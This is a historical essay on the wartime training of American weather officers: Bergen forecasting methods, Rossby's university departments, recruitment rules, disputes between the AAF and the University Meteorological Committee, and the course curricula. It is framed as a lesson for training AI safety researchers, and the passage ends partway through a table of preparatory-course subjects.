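# How the United States trained thousands of weather officers in the Second World War, and what that suggests for training AI safety researchers

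## American weather forecasting in 1940 and the shortage of forecasters

Between October 1940 and October 1944, the United States Army's air arm and five universities trained about 6,200 science students as weather officers, in about nine months each. (The air arm was called the Air Corps until June 1941 and the Army Air Forces, or AAF, after that.) In the summer of 1940 the whole country had fewer than 400 qualified forecasters. The courses trained more than the AAF needed, and it gave more than 1,800 of the graduates duties unrelated to weather. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swedish meteorologist who had come to Washington in 1926, led the academic side. Organisations that run courses and fellowships of weeks or months in AI safety, meaning research on how to make AI systems safe, are now also trying to expand a young field quickly with people trained in other subjects.

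A weather officer was a commissioned officer who forecast for flyers. *Weather Training in the AAF, 1937-1945* (Walters, 1952), an official Air Force study, lists the duties as analysing weather maps, preparing the official forecast, briefing aircrews before missions and supervising the observers. Observers were enlisted men who read the instruments, recorded and plotted the results and maintained the equipment. The Army also had enlisted forecasters, sergeants who took a six-month course and then did much the same analysis as the officers.

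### Reading the map

Weather stations across the country measured pressure, temperature, wind and cloud at the same moment and sent the figures in code by teletype. Forecasters used them to map the weather over a wide area at that moment, and forecasting from such maps is called synoptic meteorology. *Weather Workers*, Turner's history of airline forecasters, follows one through an eight-hour shift in the late 1930s. He decoded the reports, plotted them on one chart for the surface and others for the air above, and drew his analysis over the figures. This took about three hours and was done four times a day. He then predicted what each flight would meet, paying most attention to fog, headwinds, strong vertical currents and the kind of cloud in which ice forms on a wing. He briefed the pilot and the dispatcher, and he and the pilot both signed the flight papers.

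Forecasters drew their maps differently depending on who had taught them. In the older American practice, they joined places of equal pressure with lines called isobars, found the highs and lows, and predicted the weather using rules of thumb. Some of these rules, according to MIT News, were that weather generally comes from the west, high pressure goes with cold, and low pressure brings rain. The skill was in recognising patterns they had seen before, and a 1918 National Research Council report called forecasting an "art".

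The Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes and his young assistants in Bergen wanted to base forecasts on physics instead. According to *The AAF Weather Service*, a chapter of the official history of the AAF in the war, the belligerents of the First World War had cut the Scandinavians off from their usual weather reports, which pushed them to get more out of the data they had. In 1917 and 1918 they worked out that the storms of the middle latitudes form where air masses of different origin meet. An air mass is a large body of air with roughly the same temperature and moisture throughout, cold and dry if it comes from the Arctic, warm and moist if it comes from the tropics. A front is the boundary between two air masses, an idea that came from the war's battle maps. The boundary slopes because cold air is denser and lies as a wedge under the warm air. As warm air climbs the slope, it cools and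 its moisture condenses, forming belts of cloud and rain. Forecasters can learn where these belts lie relative to the front.

A Bergen-trained forecaster first asked where each body of air had come from. He then marked the fronts, judged from the winds how fast they would move, and inferred from the air on either side which airfields would have low cloud and which would be clear. The National Academy of Sciences' *Francis W. Reichelderfer* (1991), a memoir of a Navy meteorologist who took up the method early, describes the change as treating weather "in physical terms and not as exercises in isobaric geometry". The method offered pilots some hope of predicting visibility at different heights and locating the lines of squalls that could wreck an airship.

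Bjerknes's larger aim in mapping the weather was to calculate how it would change, using accurate knowledge of the atmosphere's state at one time and the laws that govern it. Dynamic meteorology is the study of the atmosphere through the equations of motion and heat. Nobody in 1940 could compute the next day's weather from these equations, and working forecasters used the theory as a guide when drawing their maps.

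The Weather Bureau, the civilian national weather service, did not adopt the Norwegian methods until the late 1930s. Byers (1960), in *Carl-Gustaf Arvid Rossby*, blames hostility from unimaginative administrators and from forecasters who were "half-educated practitioners". Horace Byers was Rossby's student and for years his closest colleague, and he wrote the memoir as a tribute. Turner instead cites the difficulty of retraining the staff and reorganising their work, and some details in the memoir fit that explanation better. Three of the Bureau's men recommended Rossby for a post there in 1926, and one of its forecasters, Richard Weightman, wrote with him on how the theory applied to American weather. Fleming (2017), in *Carl-Gustaf Rossby*, reports that the two concluded that reliable storm forecasts would need a denser network of observations. Britain also lacked the observations it needed.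 A delegation from its weather service endorsed the Norwegian methods in 1920, but fronts did not appear in the public forecast until 1933, partly because analysts could not agree where the fronts were without better measurements of the air above the ground.

### Aviation and the upper air

The Weather Bureau had observed the weather at ground level since 1870 for shippers, farmers and commodity traders, who mostly cared about conditions there. Pilots needed to know about the air higher up, and the Bureau had very little to tell them. Before 1931 it sampled the upper air mainly with instruments on kites, which rarely rose above 5,000 feet. On 1 July 1931 it began paying private pilots to carry the instruments up from four cities at five in the morning, Eastern time. A pilot earned 25 dollars, but only if he reached 13,500 feet. The flights spread to thirty stations by 1937, and twelve pilots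 died making them between 1931 and 1938.

In 1938 the Bureau switched to radiosondes, small instrument packages that rise under a balloon and radio back temperature, humidity and pressure. By 1940 it had 34 radiosonde stations, each making one ascent a day. Staff plotted the readings on a thermodynamic diagram. Because an air mass keeps its thermal character as it travels, forecasters could use the diagrams to recognise the same air from one day to the next. The readings supplied some of the measurements that Bergen analysis had lacked, but they also made forecasting harder to learn on the job, because reading the diagrams required some physics.

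*Weathering Heights* (2010), a doctoral dissertation on aeronautical meteorology, describes how meteorologists rebuilt their science around the physics of the upper air because aviation needed it. It also describes how fields such as agricultural climatology suffered from getting less attention.

Forecasting mattered more to an air force than to an airline. Before the American Eighth Air Force bombed Schweinfurt on 14 October 1943, German forecasters had worked out that the town lay in the only part of Germany with weather fit for daylight bombing. The Germans massed their fighters there, and the Eighth lost a larger share of its aircraft than on any earlier raid. Military aircraft also had to fly where no weather service existed, because regular scientific weather reporting covered little beyond Europe and North America.

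### Rossby and the five departments

Rossby joined Bjerknes in Bergen in June 1919, aged twenty, with a degree in mathematics, mechanics and astronomy and no knowledge of the atmosphere. He learned map analysis there, spent 1921 in Germany, partly at an observatory that flew kites and balloons, and then returned to Stockholm to study more mathematical physics. An American fellowship brought him to the Weather Bureau early in 1926, and he stayed until 1927. According to a 1956 profile in Time, he left in a hurry after making an unauthorised but good forecast for Charles Lindbergh's flight to Mexico.

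The Daniel Guggenheim Fund for the Promotion of Aeronautics, a private foundation, hired Rossby and sent him to California to build a weather service for an airline between Los Angeles and Oakland. Earlier airway stations had stood along the route itself, but Rossby also recruited observers to the east and west of it. By the end of the summer of 1928, his forecasters could gather and plot reports from more than 35 stations in under an hour. The airline had no weather-related mishap in 1928 or 1929. According to Byers, the Bureau soon took over the network. Turner found that the Bureau first refused, and that the network nearly collapsed when the Fund's subsidy ran out in early 1929, before someone intervened, probably at the wish of the incoming president, Herbert Hoover, whose son worked for the airline.

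American universities taught very little meteorology in those years. A Weather Bureau survey of 433 institutions in 1919 found 70 that offered any instruction in weather or climate, and eight that offered more than two courses. In 1928 Rossby moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the Guggenheim Fund had paid for a department of aeronautical engineering, and started the country's first full graduate programme in meteorology. His first students were a handful of Navy officers, and civilians followed a year later.

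At MIT he also did the research that made his name. Several kilometres up, the wind in middle latitudes blows from the west in long waves that circle the globe and largely determine the weather below. In 1939 Rossby derived the speed at which they travel:

$$c = U - \frac{\beta L^2}{4\pi^2}$$

Here *c* is the eastward speed of the wave, *U* the average speed of the west wind, *L* the wavelength, and β the rate at which the turning effect of the earth's rotation increases towards the north. When *L* is small, the second term hardly matters and the wave drifts east with the wind, but when *L* is large enough, the wave moves west against it. At a length in between, 2π√(U/β), the wave stands still. For an average wind of 10 metres a second at 45 degrees north, that length is about 4,900 kilometres. A forecaster who can measure the waves therefore has some idea whether a spell of weather will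 move on or stay put. The formula is fairly typical of dynamic meteorology in that it drastically simplifies the atmosphere, treating it as two-dimensional and without moisture, but gives an answer that a person with a map could use.

By then the Weather Bureau had a new chief. Francis Reichelderfer, the Navy meteorologist in the memoir, took over in 1938. NOAA's *Francis Reichelderfer* recounts that the Navy had sent him to Bergen in 1931 to study fronts and air masses. His friend Rossby returned to the Bureau in 1939 as assistant chief for research and education, and soon left for the University of Chicago. Byers dates the move to 1941, but Rossby was already running the cadet course there by the autumn of 1940, so he must have moved earlier.

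Chicago's department was partly his own idea. The University of Chicago Magazine's *Pilot program* reports that in early 1939 he wrote to the president of MIT, whose brother Arthur Compton was a physicist at Chicago, to propose a programme there. The university decided it could not afford one. Ten months later, with Europe at war, Byers independently made the same proposal, Arthur Compton argued that it would contribute to national defence, and a donor gave $15,000. The new institute opened in 1940 with fifteen students from the Weather Bureau and the federal aviation agency.

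The department at the University of California at Los Angeles (UCLA) was just as new. In early 1940, Rossby worked hard to bring over Jacob Bjerknes, Vilhelm's son and a co-author of the theory of fronts (Cushman 2005, *Bergen South*). Bjerknes held off signing until he and Rossby had arranged for another Bergen meteorologist, Jørgen Holmboe, to come from MIT. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) had taught the subject since 1933, and New York University had set up its department in 1938.

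Chicago gave its first course in meteorology in the autumn of 1940, and UCLA was still hiring, so *The AAF Weather Service* is too generous in describing all five programmes as well established by that summer. The departments did share an outlook, since Bergen-trained scientists or their followers dominated every one except Caltech, where Irving Krick was in charge.

### The count of July 1940

France fell in June 1940, and the Air Corps was planning to expand quickly. In July a committee of the Weather Bureau, the Army and the Navy counted the qualified forecasters in the United States and estimated how many more the government services needed immediately.

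| Employer | Qualified forecasters | More needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| Weather Bureau | 150 | 25 to 30 |
| Airlines | 94 | not estimated |
| Army | 62 | 175 |
| Navy | 46 | 80 |
| Universities and others | 25 | not estimated |
| Total | 377 | 280 to 285 |

The committee must have defined "qualified" strictly, because the Army's school for enlisted forecasters had graduated about fifty men a year since 1937, which alone would come to more than 62. Still, officers were scarce. Walters found that early in 1940 the Air Corps had fewer than 30 officers with advanced training in meteorology, and that on 8 July its tactical organisations had only one man formally assigned as a weather officer.

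The Army caused much of the shortage itself. It sent at most eight officers a year to study at MIT and Caltech, and it took only pilots, preferably with four years' commissioned service and a recommendation from an officer who had already taken the course. At that rate, training 175 new forecasters would have taken more than two decades. The airlines could not spare their forecasters, and the Weather Bureau was also short of them.

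That summer the Air Corps stopped insisting on pilots. Its weather staff proposed sending 30 recent graduates in mathematics and physics to the universities as cadets, and General Henry Arnold, the head of the Air Corps, raised the number to 40. When he saw the July count, he decided that 40 was far too few. His staff asked the five universities by radiogram how many students they could take, and the total, 150, became the target for the first class. Even if every cadet passed, the class would fall 25 short of the Army's stated need.

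### The courses in outline

The first cadets began in October 1940. Walters reports that 116 had enrolled by early that month, while *The AAF Weather Service* gives the number as almost 150. They took what later became the A course, a graduate course in meteorology that led to a commission as a weather officer. It lasted nine months at first and later 33 weeks. The five universities taught it until June 1944. From January 1943 the AAF also taught it at its own technical schools, first at Grand Rapids in Michigan and then at Chanute Field in Illinois, where the last class finished in October 1944.

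By late 1942 the AAF was running out of students with enough mathematics and physics, so it added two courses to prepare students for the A course. The B course took about six months and the C course about twelve. Between February 1943 and February 1944, six colleges and universities taught the B course and sixteen taught the C course. A University Meteorological Committee, which the five universities and the AAF had formed in the autumn of 1942, recruited the cadets and advised on the teaching.

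The five universities trained unequal numbers of people. Chicago trained more than 1,700 meteorologists during the war. UCLA, together with the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, trained over 1,400 people, some of them in oceanography, and MIT trained 994 officers. Caltech trained only a few hundred, according to Cushman.

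## Recruiting the cadets, and the dispute over who controlled the courses

The first weather cadets who were not going to fly were men who had failed flying training. In the spring of 1940 the Air Corps was expanding its flying schools and expected to need 26 meteorology instructors. Officers searched the files for failed trainees with the right education, found twenty, and sent them to MIT in July for a summer school of ten and a half weeks. Walters regards this group as the precedent for training weather officers who were not pilots.

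### Filling the first classes

Once Arnold's staff settled on a first class of 150, the Air Corps had only the late summer to fill it, and it turned to university placement offices and alumni associations. MIT wrote to 150 to 200 colleges and universities in the eastern states asking for applicants. Caltech did the same in the West with help from the Air Corps' regional weather officer, and UCLA joined later. Rossby gave out 200 application forms. Reichelderfer, who was finding meteorologists for a federal scheme that trained civilian pilots, agreed to steer some of its 100 students towards the Air Corps.

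Applicants needed an engineering degree, or another degree with two years of mathematics and one of physics, according to *Tuskegee (Weather) Airmen* (White 2006), a history of the Army's Black meteorologists. They could be no older than 26 when commissioned, and they had to pass the medical examination for reserve officers instead of the one for flyers. The medical rule helped men such as Charles Anderson, a chemistry graduate who wanted to fly but had poor eyesight, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. Captain Arthur Merewether, who ran the Air Corps weather section, read each application himself. The first class still began short of its target, but the second was easier to fill. The Air Corps announced 150 places in May 1941, closed the list after eleven days, and began training 182 cadets that summer.

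After Pearl Harbor the classes grew faster than the supply of qualified men. The universities took 440 cadets in March 1942 and 400 more in September. Industry and the other armed services wanted the same people, and the Army often put qualified recruits into other work before the weather service could claim them. The AAF responded by widening the entry rules several times in a year:

- Soon after Pearl Harbor it admitted college seniors over twenty who had not yet graduated, and Army officers who agreed to serve three years with the air arm after the course.
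- In May 1942 it began enlisting students in a reserve that left them at college until a place came free.
- Late that spring it raised the age limit from 26 to 30. A survey had found a fair number of qualified men above the old limit, and the weather service argued that forecasting called for the judgment and steadiness that come with age anyway.
- In October 1942 it cut the required time at college from three years to two.

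Calculus and physics remained compulsory for the A course, and Walters concludes that the October change reduced the scientific preparation only slightly. That is probably right for October, since a student two years into an engineering degree would normally have taken both subjects. The drop since 1940 looks larger, because White lists differential equations among the original requirements, and by early 1942 they were only desirable. Dynamic meteorology uses differential equations, so a cadet who hadn't studied them had to learn the mathematics and the meteorology together.

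### The committee in Chicago

To save time, AAF headquarters gave up its right to review applications soon after Pearl Harbor. Boards that examined aviation cadets still had a nominal say, but the universities' admissions offices did most of the selecting. By the autumn of 1942 these offices were finding fewer new men for the same effort. The Army's search of its own camps was going only moderately well. Few soldiers had heard of the programme, the boards that chose officer candidates did not understand how urgent the need was or what sort of man the weather service wanted, and commanding officers were slow to endorse applications from good men because they would lose them.

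In October Brigadier General Harold McClelland, who directed the AAF's technical services, proposed that the five universities form a committee to work more closely with the AAF. Each university and the AAF appointed two members to this University Meteorological Committee (UMC), and Rossby chaired its executive subcommittee. Its office was in his institute at Chicago. Joseph Kaplan, a UCLA physicist, headed the recruiting board until Robert Kimball from the MIT admissions office replaced him. The AAF placed a branch of its personnel division in the same office to deal with the Army.

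Everyone understood that the UMC would recruit. Nobody said plainly whether it could also direct the teaching, and this caused trouble within weeks.

The recruiting campaign opened in November with newspaper articles, radio programmes and direct mail. Anyone interested could write to "Weather, University of Chicago" for a brochure and a form. All applications, whether sent by post or through the Army, went to Chicago, where AAF representatives and experienced readers of college transcripts checked which courses each man had taken. They considered about half of those who answered the campaign to be possible weather officers.

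The campaign also covered the new B and C courses, so it had three sets of entry rules to explain.

| Course | Age | Schooling required | Length | Status while studying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 30 | two years of college, with calculus and physics | 33 weeks | aviation cadet |
| B | 18 to 30 | college algebra, trigonometry, analytic geometry and a year of physics | about 6 months | private |
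| C | 18 to 21 | high-school diploma with two years of mathematics and one of science | about 12 months | private |

On 15 December 1942, Sarrel Gleason, a consultant to the AAF, described the new courses to Harvard students in a common room. The Harvard Crimson's *New Meteorology Program Lowers Math Requirement* (1942) had advertised the talk by promising "far less stringent" mathematics and a probable commission. The newspaper wrote beforehand that 85 per cent of those who completed the programme went overseas, but afterwards that 85 per cent of those who completed the A course would receive commissions. One of these statements is probably a reporter's mistake. Either way, students heard that they would probably receive a commission if they passed, and AAF officers later felt bound to honour this.

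### The ban on volunteers

The armed services stopped taking volunteers on 15 December, the day Gleason spoke, under an executive order President Roosevelt had signed on the 5th. Men would now enter through the draft. The weather courses relied entirely on men who had applied for them, and the five universities were due to start about 1,750 cadets on 4 January.

AAF personnel officers first asked to call up enough men from the Air Corps' enlisted reserve to fill the January class. The personnel section of the Army's General Staff refused because enough ordinary applications were still pending. It suggested that the AAF canvass the reservists and encourage them to volunteer before the deadline. By the end of December the AAF had persuaded the Secretary of War to let it keep taking a limited number of men as "voluntary inductees" until 31 January 1943.

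An applicant for the A course went before an aviation cadet board. If the board approved him, it gave him a letter certifying his qualifications. He took the letter to his local draft board within a set number of days and asked to be drafted. The Army then sent him to a basic training centre at Boca Raton in Florida, where he waited for a place at a university or at the AAF's own school. Applicants for the B and C courses followed much the same route, except that the UMC judged their papers. Each man asked to be drafted on the understanding that the Army would send him to study meteorology, which was slightly risky because he was already in the Army when he found out whether it would.

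Draft boards found the procedure hard to understand and worked through it slowly. By 9 January the UMC had accepted 1,692 civilians for the B course, of whom the Army had inducted 40, and 1,346 for the C course, of whom it had inducted 215. Both courses started two weeks late, partly because of these delays and partly because the colleges took longer than expected to turn dormitories into barracks. Walters thinks the procedure brought the A course several hundred cadets at most, and the AAF filled the rest of the places largely from its reserve.

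Few other kinds of training could take voluntary inductees, and the War Department did not want the exception advertised. For some weeks the colleges had to approach likely students confidentially, without newspaper publicity. The Department relaxed this restriction a little in late January. Twenty-nine colleges and the AAF sponsored a radio broadcast on 4 February, and The Harvard Crimson's *Meteorologists Needed for Army* reported the broadcast's message that men were still "desperately needed" for all three courses. Recruiting closed about a month later with the quotas full.

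### Who was accepted

During the winter of 1942-43 the UMC screened about 30,000 applications and accepted about 10,000. These figures combine the A, B and C courses, so they do not show how selective each one was. The brochures had also already told applicants which subjects they needed, so the one-in-three acceptance rate is weak evidence about ability.

The Army General Classification Test is a better guide. The Army used it to judge how quickly a man was likely to learn. Recruits answered questions on vocabulary and arithmetic and counted blocks in drawings. The psychologists who designed the test scaled it so that the average would be about 100 and roughly one man in six would score 120 or more. At six institutions that Walters calls typical, the B students averaged 132 and the C students 128. On a bell curve with that scale, men who scored above 120 would average about 130, so the UMC's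 transcript readers had picked men about as able, on this test, as the Army would have got by taking anyone over 120. A score of 120 was the minimum the Army set for enlisted weather observers in 1940, and only cryptographers had a minimum as high. Some of the colleges later reported that these students were well above their usual undergraduates.

The weather service also considered it essential for officers to be able to lead and to explain the weather to pilots clearly and persuasively, abilities that transcripts do not show. Early in 1943, inspectors were already complaining about weather officers who could not talk a pilot through a forecast.

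### The C course and its critics

The C course was the idea of Gordon Chalmers, president of Kenyon College in Ohio. He went to McClelland that autumn and suggested that small colleges with good mathematics and physics departments could prepare students for the A course. The draft had emptied their classrooms, and they were keen to help the services, both out of patriotism and because they needed the money. Chalmers argued that they could bring able high-school graduates up to the standard of the A course in twelve months, which would open a source of recruits the five universities could not use.

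Rossby had grave doubts. He advised his colleagues to "proceed cautiously", said he trusted the teaching at larger institutions more, and expected to find enough men for a six-month course without using small colleges. Kaplan was unenthusiastic but willing to be persuaded. The AAF's Military Personnel Division also expected the six-month course to attract enough men, and thought a year of preparation was too expensive and too long for the students' morale.

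Colonel Don Zimmerman, the AAF's Director of Weather, overruled them. He wrote that the draft was causing potential cadets to leave college, and that the Navy and other agencies were quickly taking the able ones. He also cited an admittedly incomplete analysis of the Army's enlisted reserve, which suggested that fewer than one man in a hundred would qualify for the six-month course. The Personnel Division gave in, on the understanding that the AAF would use the longer course only as much as it had to.

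Later enrolment supports Zimmerman on supply. The AAF planned for 3,000 students to start the B course in March 1943, but only about 1,600 did. The ban on volunteers and the slow draft boards must explain some of the gap, so it does not prove that there weren't enough men. Nobody found out who was right about the quality of the teaching, because none of the C students went on to the A course they had been preparing for. The AAF started its last A class in October 1943, four months before the first C students finished.

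Rossby also suspected the colleges' motives. In April 1943 he warned that without strong meteorologists in charge, the preparatory courses might become "a football for the benefit of the colleges" and not serve the weather service. He had some reason for suspicion, because several colleges had become less interested in the C course when they saw a chance of a larger contract with the Army Specialized Training Program, which sent soldiers to college. Amherst College in Massachusetts had room for between 1,000 and 2,000 soldiers but could expect at most 200 from the C course, and its administrators feared that signing the smaller contract would lose them the larger one. Two offices at AAF headquarters proposed handing all AAF college courses to the Services of Supply, the part of the Army that ran that program. Zimmerman's office refused, saying that the need for weather officers was too urgent.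 The AAF reassured the colleges, and twelve of them, including Amherst, started the C course in February.

### Four claims to authority

Nobody was clearly in charge of weather training in 1942. The Directorate of Weather, the headquarters office that Zimmerman led, was responsible for forecasting throughout the AAF and arranged the officers' courses with the universities. The Technical Training Command ran the AAF's technical schools, including those for enlisted weathermen. In July 1942 it also posted a detachment of one officer and five enlisted men to each of the five universities. The first cadets had lived much like other students, choosing their own rooms and wearing no uniforms. The detachments introduced uniforms, barracks, drill and parades.

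The Directorate told the detachment officers that they would also represent it on training, although it had no direct authority over them. By September the Director was complaining that some had taken this as permission to meddle in the teaching, and that drill was disrupting the timetable. The headquarters officer responsible for individual training ordered the detachments to keep to administration and military matters. This seems to have worked, because two months later the acting Director thanked them for their consideration.

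Major General Robert Olds, who commanded the Second Air Force, tried to leave the system. The weather service could not promise him enough forecasters for his new airfields for months. He blamed this on poor planning, and also objected to having anyone on his bases who answered to another commander. In September he opened his own five-month forecasters' course at the University of Utah, with five officers and 75 enlisted men. The enlisted men needed only a high-school education with a year each of algebra and physics. The Directorate persuaded Arnold that it had to keep control of the weather service, and Olds had to give up his plans. When the weather service examined 32 of the Utah graduates in March 1944, 24 failed. The examiners were not neutral, since their service had opposed the course, but the high failure rate suggests that the Directorate was right to worry about entry standards.

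The UMC's arrival in November reopened the question of who was in charge. Its members assumed they controlled the academic side of the programme and answered only to the Directorate, but the generals at the Technical Training Command disagreed. Major General Walter Weaver, who led the Command, objected to anyone outside the Command controlling a course he was responsible for. Brigadier General Clinton Howard thought Chicago was too far from its headquarters in Southern Pines, North Carolina. Howard also saw no reason to teach the humanities to future weather officers, and Weaver thought the B and C courses were too long. Both men believed the AAF was training too many weather officers.

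The generals were right on this last point, and AAF headquarters cut its own estimate of the need in May 1943. There is no sign that anyone took their objection seriously in January. It must have been easy to dismiss because it came from officers who were also fighting for control of the courses.

The Directorate complained that it was supposed to set up training programmes, which meant checking how good the teaching was, but could not write directly to the officer at a university. A message had to pass through the Director of Individual Training, the head of the Technical Training Command and the head of a training district before it reached the detachment. At Southern Pines the officer handling the weather courses, Lieutenant Colonel James Thompson, knew little about their history and made decisions slowly. University staff who gave up on this route and wrote directly to the Directorate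 received no answer. The Directorate said it had no authority to give one.

The colleges that taught the B and C courses also resented Chicago. The UMC had given the curriculum and examinations for these courses to a subcommittee under W. L. Hart, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota. Hart came to think that Rossby and the other university men did not understand the problems of teaching undergraduates. Carl Allendoerfer of Haverford College, who was advising the AAF, wrote that the colleges were glad to work with the Army but resented being "appendages of the University of Chicago". He thought that only Hart had been willing to handle details and make decisions, and that Rossby had made Hart's position untenable. Hart resigned as chairman in February 1943. Allendoerfer had a stake in the dispute, since Haverford taught the C course, but other descriptions of Rossby make the charge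 believable. The biographical entry *Byers, Horace Robert* says Rossby was known for disregarding financial and administrative details, which Byers handled for him. Time's *Man's Milieu* says he let unopened letters pile up until their senders had stopped expecting a reply.

### The settlement of February 1943

Early in February officers from the Directorate and the Technical Training Command met and agreed that orders about the courses would go only through military channels, from the commanding general of the AAF to the Technical Training Command, then to its districts, and finally to the detachments. The Director of Individual Training had to approve every programme and every change to it. The UMC became an advisory body to the Command on training and to the Directorate on research and forecasting technique, and it could still study the curricula and recommend changes. The same terms applied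 to the B and C courses.

The Command therefore gained the most, and the Directorate lost some influence along with the UMC. Time nevertheless reported that the government had put Rossby "in charge" of the training. He was its leading academic and best-known recruiter, but his committee had only believed, for about three months, that it controlled the teaching.

The UMC could no longer give orders, but it kept the examinations. Its staff wrote standard papers for the colleges and compared scores across them, which gave the staff a fairly good idea of how each college was teaching. The detachment commanders nearly always accepted a college's recommendation when a student failed or cheated. Walters found no serious friction on the campuses, and most of the dispute seems to have stayed among senior people.

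Rossby was unhappy with the settlement. On 18 April 1943 he wrote to Edward Bowles, special assistant to the Secretary of War, that no other country in this war or the last had confined its leading meteorologists to basic teaching. He complained that people with at most eight months of training controlled policy and the practical use of forecasts. By his count, the two headquarters offices that now controlled the courses had no more than four professional meteorologists between them. The people he was complaining about had graduated from the kind of course his own committee had helped to run, so his complaint implied that the course could train forecasters but not people fit to direct forecasting.

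His practical complaint was about delay. That spring the AAF had abolished the Directorate of Weather and split its work among the Weather Wing in Asheville, an information office in Washington and the Technical Training Command in Southern Pines. After fair criticism of the cadet course, the UMC had asked headquarters for a set of charts for teaching tropical weather. Thirteen days later nobody had started on them, and they would come too late for the class then in training.

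Turner (2005), in *Aviation, World War II, and the reformation of American meteorological culture*, argues that a small group who began on the edge of American meteorology changed it by using crises to win the support of powerful outside organizations. This fits the way Rossby built up the departments and filled them with cadets. The quarrel of 1943 shows the drawback of such support, because the Army paid for the courses and did not let the professors run them. Rossby wanted the professors to have the influence on policy that he thought their expertise deserved, but complaining to Bowles does not seem to have won it.

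Relations later improved. In the late spring Thompson moved his office from Southern Pines to Chicago, where he could talk to the UMC directly. After a wider AAF Training Command absorbed the Technical Training Command, it put Major B. L. Wiggin, a trained weather officer, in charge of meteorology courses at its headquarters in Fort Worth. Rossby called Wiggin's understanding of the programme a great help. The two sides then settled the length and content of the A course without much trouble, at frequent meetings of a committee that could not impose its decisions.

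## What the courses taught, and how well

Before relations improved, the AAF and the professors had argued about how long the A course should be. In the autumn of 1942 the Directorate of Weather needed officers so badly that it wanted to cut the course from nine months to seven. Rossby strongly resisted and argued for a plan that the AAF's own members of the UMC had suggested. It had three 11-week terms with a week's break between terms, about eight months in all. After Pearl Harbor, the AAF had already commissioned the class of July 1941 six weeks early, after seven and a half months of training.

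The Directorate also wanted the schools to teach roughly the same things. It asked the five universities and the AAF's new school at Grand Rapids for outlines for a 33-week course, found all the universities' outlines unsatisfactory, and approved the one from Grand Rapids. Colonel Don McNeal, the school's director of training, had written it. He had trained at an Army school for weather observers in 1918.

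### The A course

At first each university taught the cadets its own graduate course, though all five were versions of MIT's. Chicago's cadets in 1940-41 spent 16 hours a week in the meteorological laboratory every term, more than on anything else. They had lectures on dynamic meteorology all year and on synoptic meteorology in the first two terms. They also had four hours a week of descriptive meteorology in the first term, replaced by the third term with four hours on the physics of the high atmosphere and four of practice in observing the upper air.

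By June 1941, 112 men in the five universities' first class had passed. That was nearly the whole class by Walters's enrolment figure, or about three-quarters of it by the figure in the AAF's official history.

Early in 1944 the AAF's Training Command issued an outline of the course as the schools then taught it. Byers, who was acting chairman of the UMC, agreed that standardising the course had done much good, but hoped the document did not mean "freezing" the curriculum of a young science. Its main subjects were these:

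| Subject | Hours | What the cadets did |
|---|---|---|
| Surface charts and forecasting | 511 | plotted and analysed weather maps, wrote daily forecasts and forecasts for flight routes |
| Auxiliary charts | 176 | drew and used charts and diagrams of the upper air |
| Air mass analysis | 112 | identified air masses and worked out how they were changing |
| Observers' work | 108 | took readings, repaired instruments, sent reports by teletype |
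| Dynamic meteorology | 99 | studied motion and heat in the atmosphere, including waves and turbulence |
| Single-station analysis | 90 | drew a regional map from one station's readings |
| World geography and climate | 75 | studied regional climates, above all in the war zones |
| Synoptic meteorology | 66 | heard lectures on pressure, fog, thunderstorms and fronts |

Cadets also learned to observe the weather from an aircraft, forecast more than 48 hours ahead, predict ocean swell and operate radiosondes. They spent 24 hours learning how to run a weather station.

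The eight subjects in the table total 1,237 hours. University cadets had six hours of class a day, six days a week, or 1,188 hours in 33 weeks, so the universities probably taught less than the full outline. The outline fits the AAF's own school better, because classes there took seven hours a day.

Nearly three-quarters of the hours in the table went to practice with charts, and 8 per cent went to dynamic meteorology. The six-month course for enlisted forecasters in 1941-42 had a similar balance, with 340 of its 910 hours spent on surface maps and forecasting. The officers spent 50 per cent more time on surface maps and learned more theory. They also arrived with calculus and college physics, while the enlisted trainees needed only high-school mathematics and physics.

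### A cadet's week

Judging by the timetables, a cadet at one of the universities ordinarily had about six hours of class and four of supervised study a day, six days a week, or 60 hours in all. He spent about two hours in the laboratory or the field for every hour of lectures, which comes to roughly 12 hours of lectures and 24 of practical work a week.

At Chicago, one professor with one or two assistants might lecture to 160 cadets or more, and lectures at Chicago and New York University sometimes had more than 350. Laboratory classes had 30 to 50 cadets with two or three instructors, and cadets worked in groups of six to practise taking observations.

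In the laboratory, the student drew a surface map from coded reports, much as an airline forecaster did, and checked it against charts of the air above. A constant-level chart showed the pressure at one height across the region. A vertical cross-section showed a slice of the atmosphere along a line of stations. An energy diagram showed whether air that began to rise would keep rising, which is how thunderstorms form.

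The isentropic chart needed more physics. Air cools as it rises and warms as it sinks, so its temperature alone does not show where it came from. Meteorologists therefore calculate its potential temperature, the temperature it would have if someone brought it down to a standard pressure of 1,000 millibars without adding or removing heat:

$$\theta = T\left(\frac{1000}{p}\right)^{0.286}$$

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvin and *p* the pressure in millibars. Air at 700 millibars and 270 K (about −3 °C) has a potential temperature of about 299 K. The air keeps this value as long as no water condenses in it and it neither gains nor loses heat. A cadet could therefore draw the surface where the potential temperature was 299 K, follow the air along it from one day's chart to the next, and see where moist air was climbing and likely to form cloud.

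Single-station analysis was meant for places where no other reports came in, such as an island or an airfield near the front. The cadet had to draw a surface map and a three-kilometre map of a large area around the station, using only its surface readings, winds aloft and radiosonde ascent. The winds were a good clue because, in the northern hemisphere, a wind that turns clockwise with height usually means warmer air is moving in, and one that turns counterclockwise usually means colder air is.

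Each cadet then wrote forecasts, some for imaginary missions and some for past weather in the theatres of war. Groups of 30 to 40 cadets used part of the laboratory time to discuss the lectures. The cadets took a weekly examination on all their subjects. The Army fitted drill and military classes into their remaining free time until late 1943, when it began sending cadets to Boca Raton for basic training before the course.

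Cadets at the AAF's school worked slightly longer. They had seven hours of class, an hour and a half of military and physical training, and two and a quarter hours of compulsory study, nearly eleven hours a day in all.

### The preparatory courses

The subject lists for the B and C courses do not include meteorology. Students had about 49 hours of academic work a week, a little over half of it in class and the rest in study periods, plus an hour and a half of drill and exercise a day. The weekly classes were as follows (in a recitation, students answered questions and worked problems).

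| Subject | B course, 26 weeks | C course, 48 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 hours of lectures, 4 of recitation | 3 hours of lectures, 3 of recitation |
| Mechanics and vector analysis | 3 hours of lectures, 4 of laboratory | 3 hours of lectures, 2 of recitation |
| Physics | not listed | 2 hours of lectures, 2 of discussion, 2 of laboratory |
| Geography | 3 hours of lectures | 2 hours of lectures, 1 of recitation |
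| English | 3 hours of recitation | 7 hours, with history |

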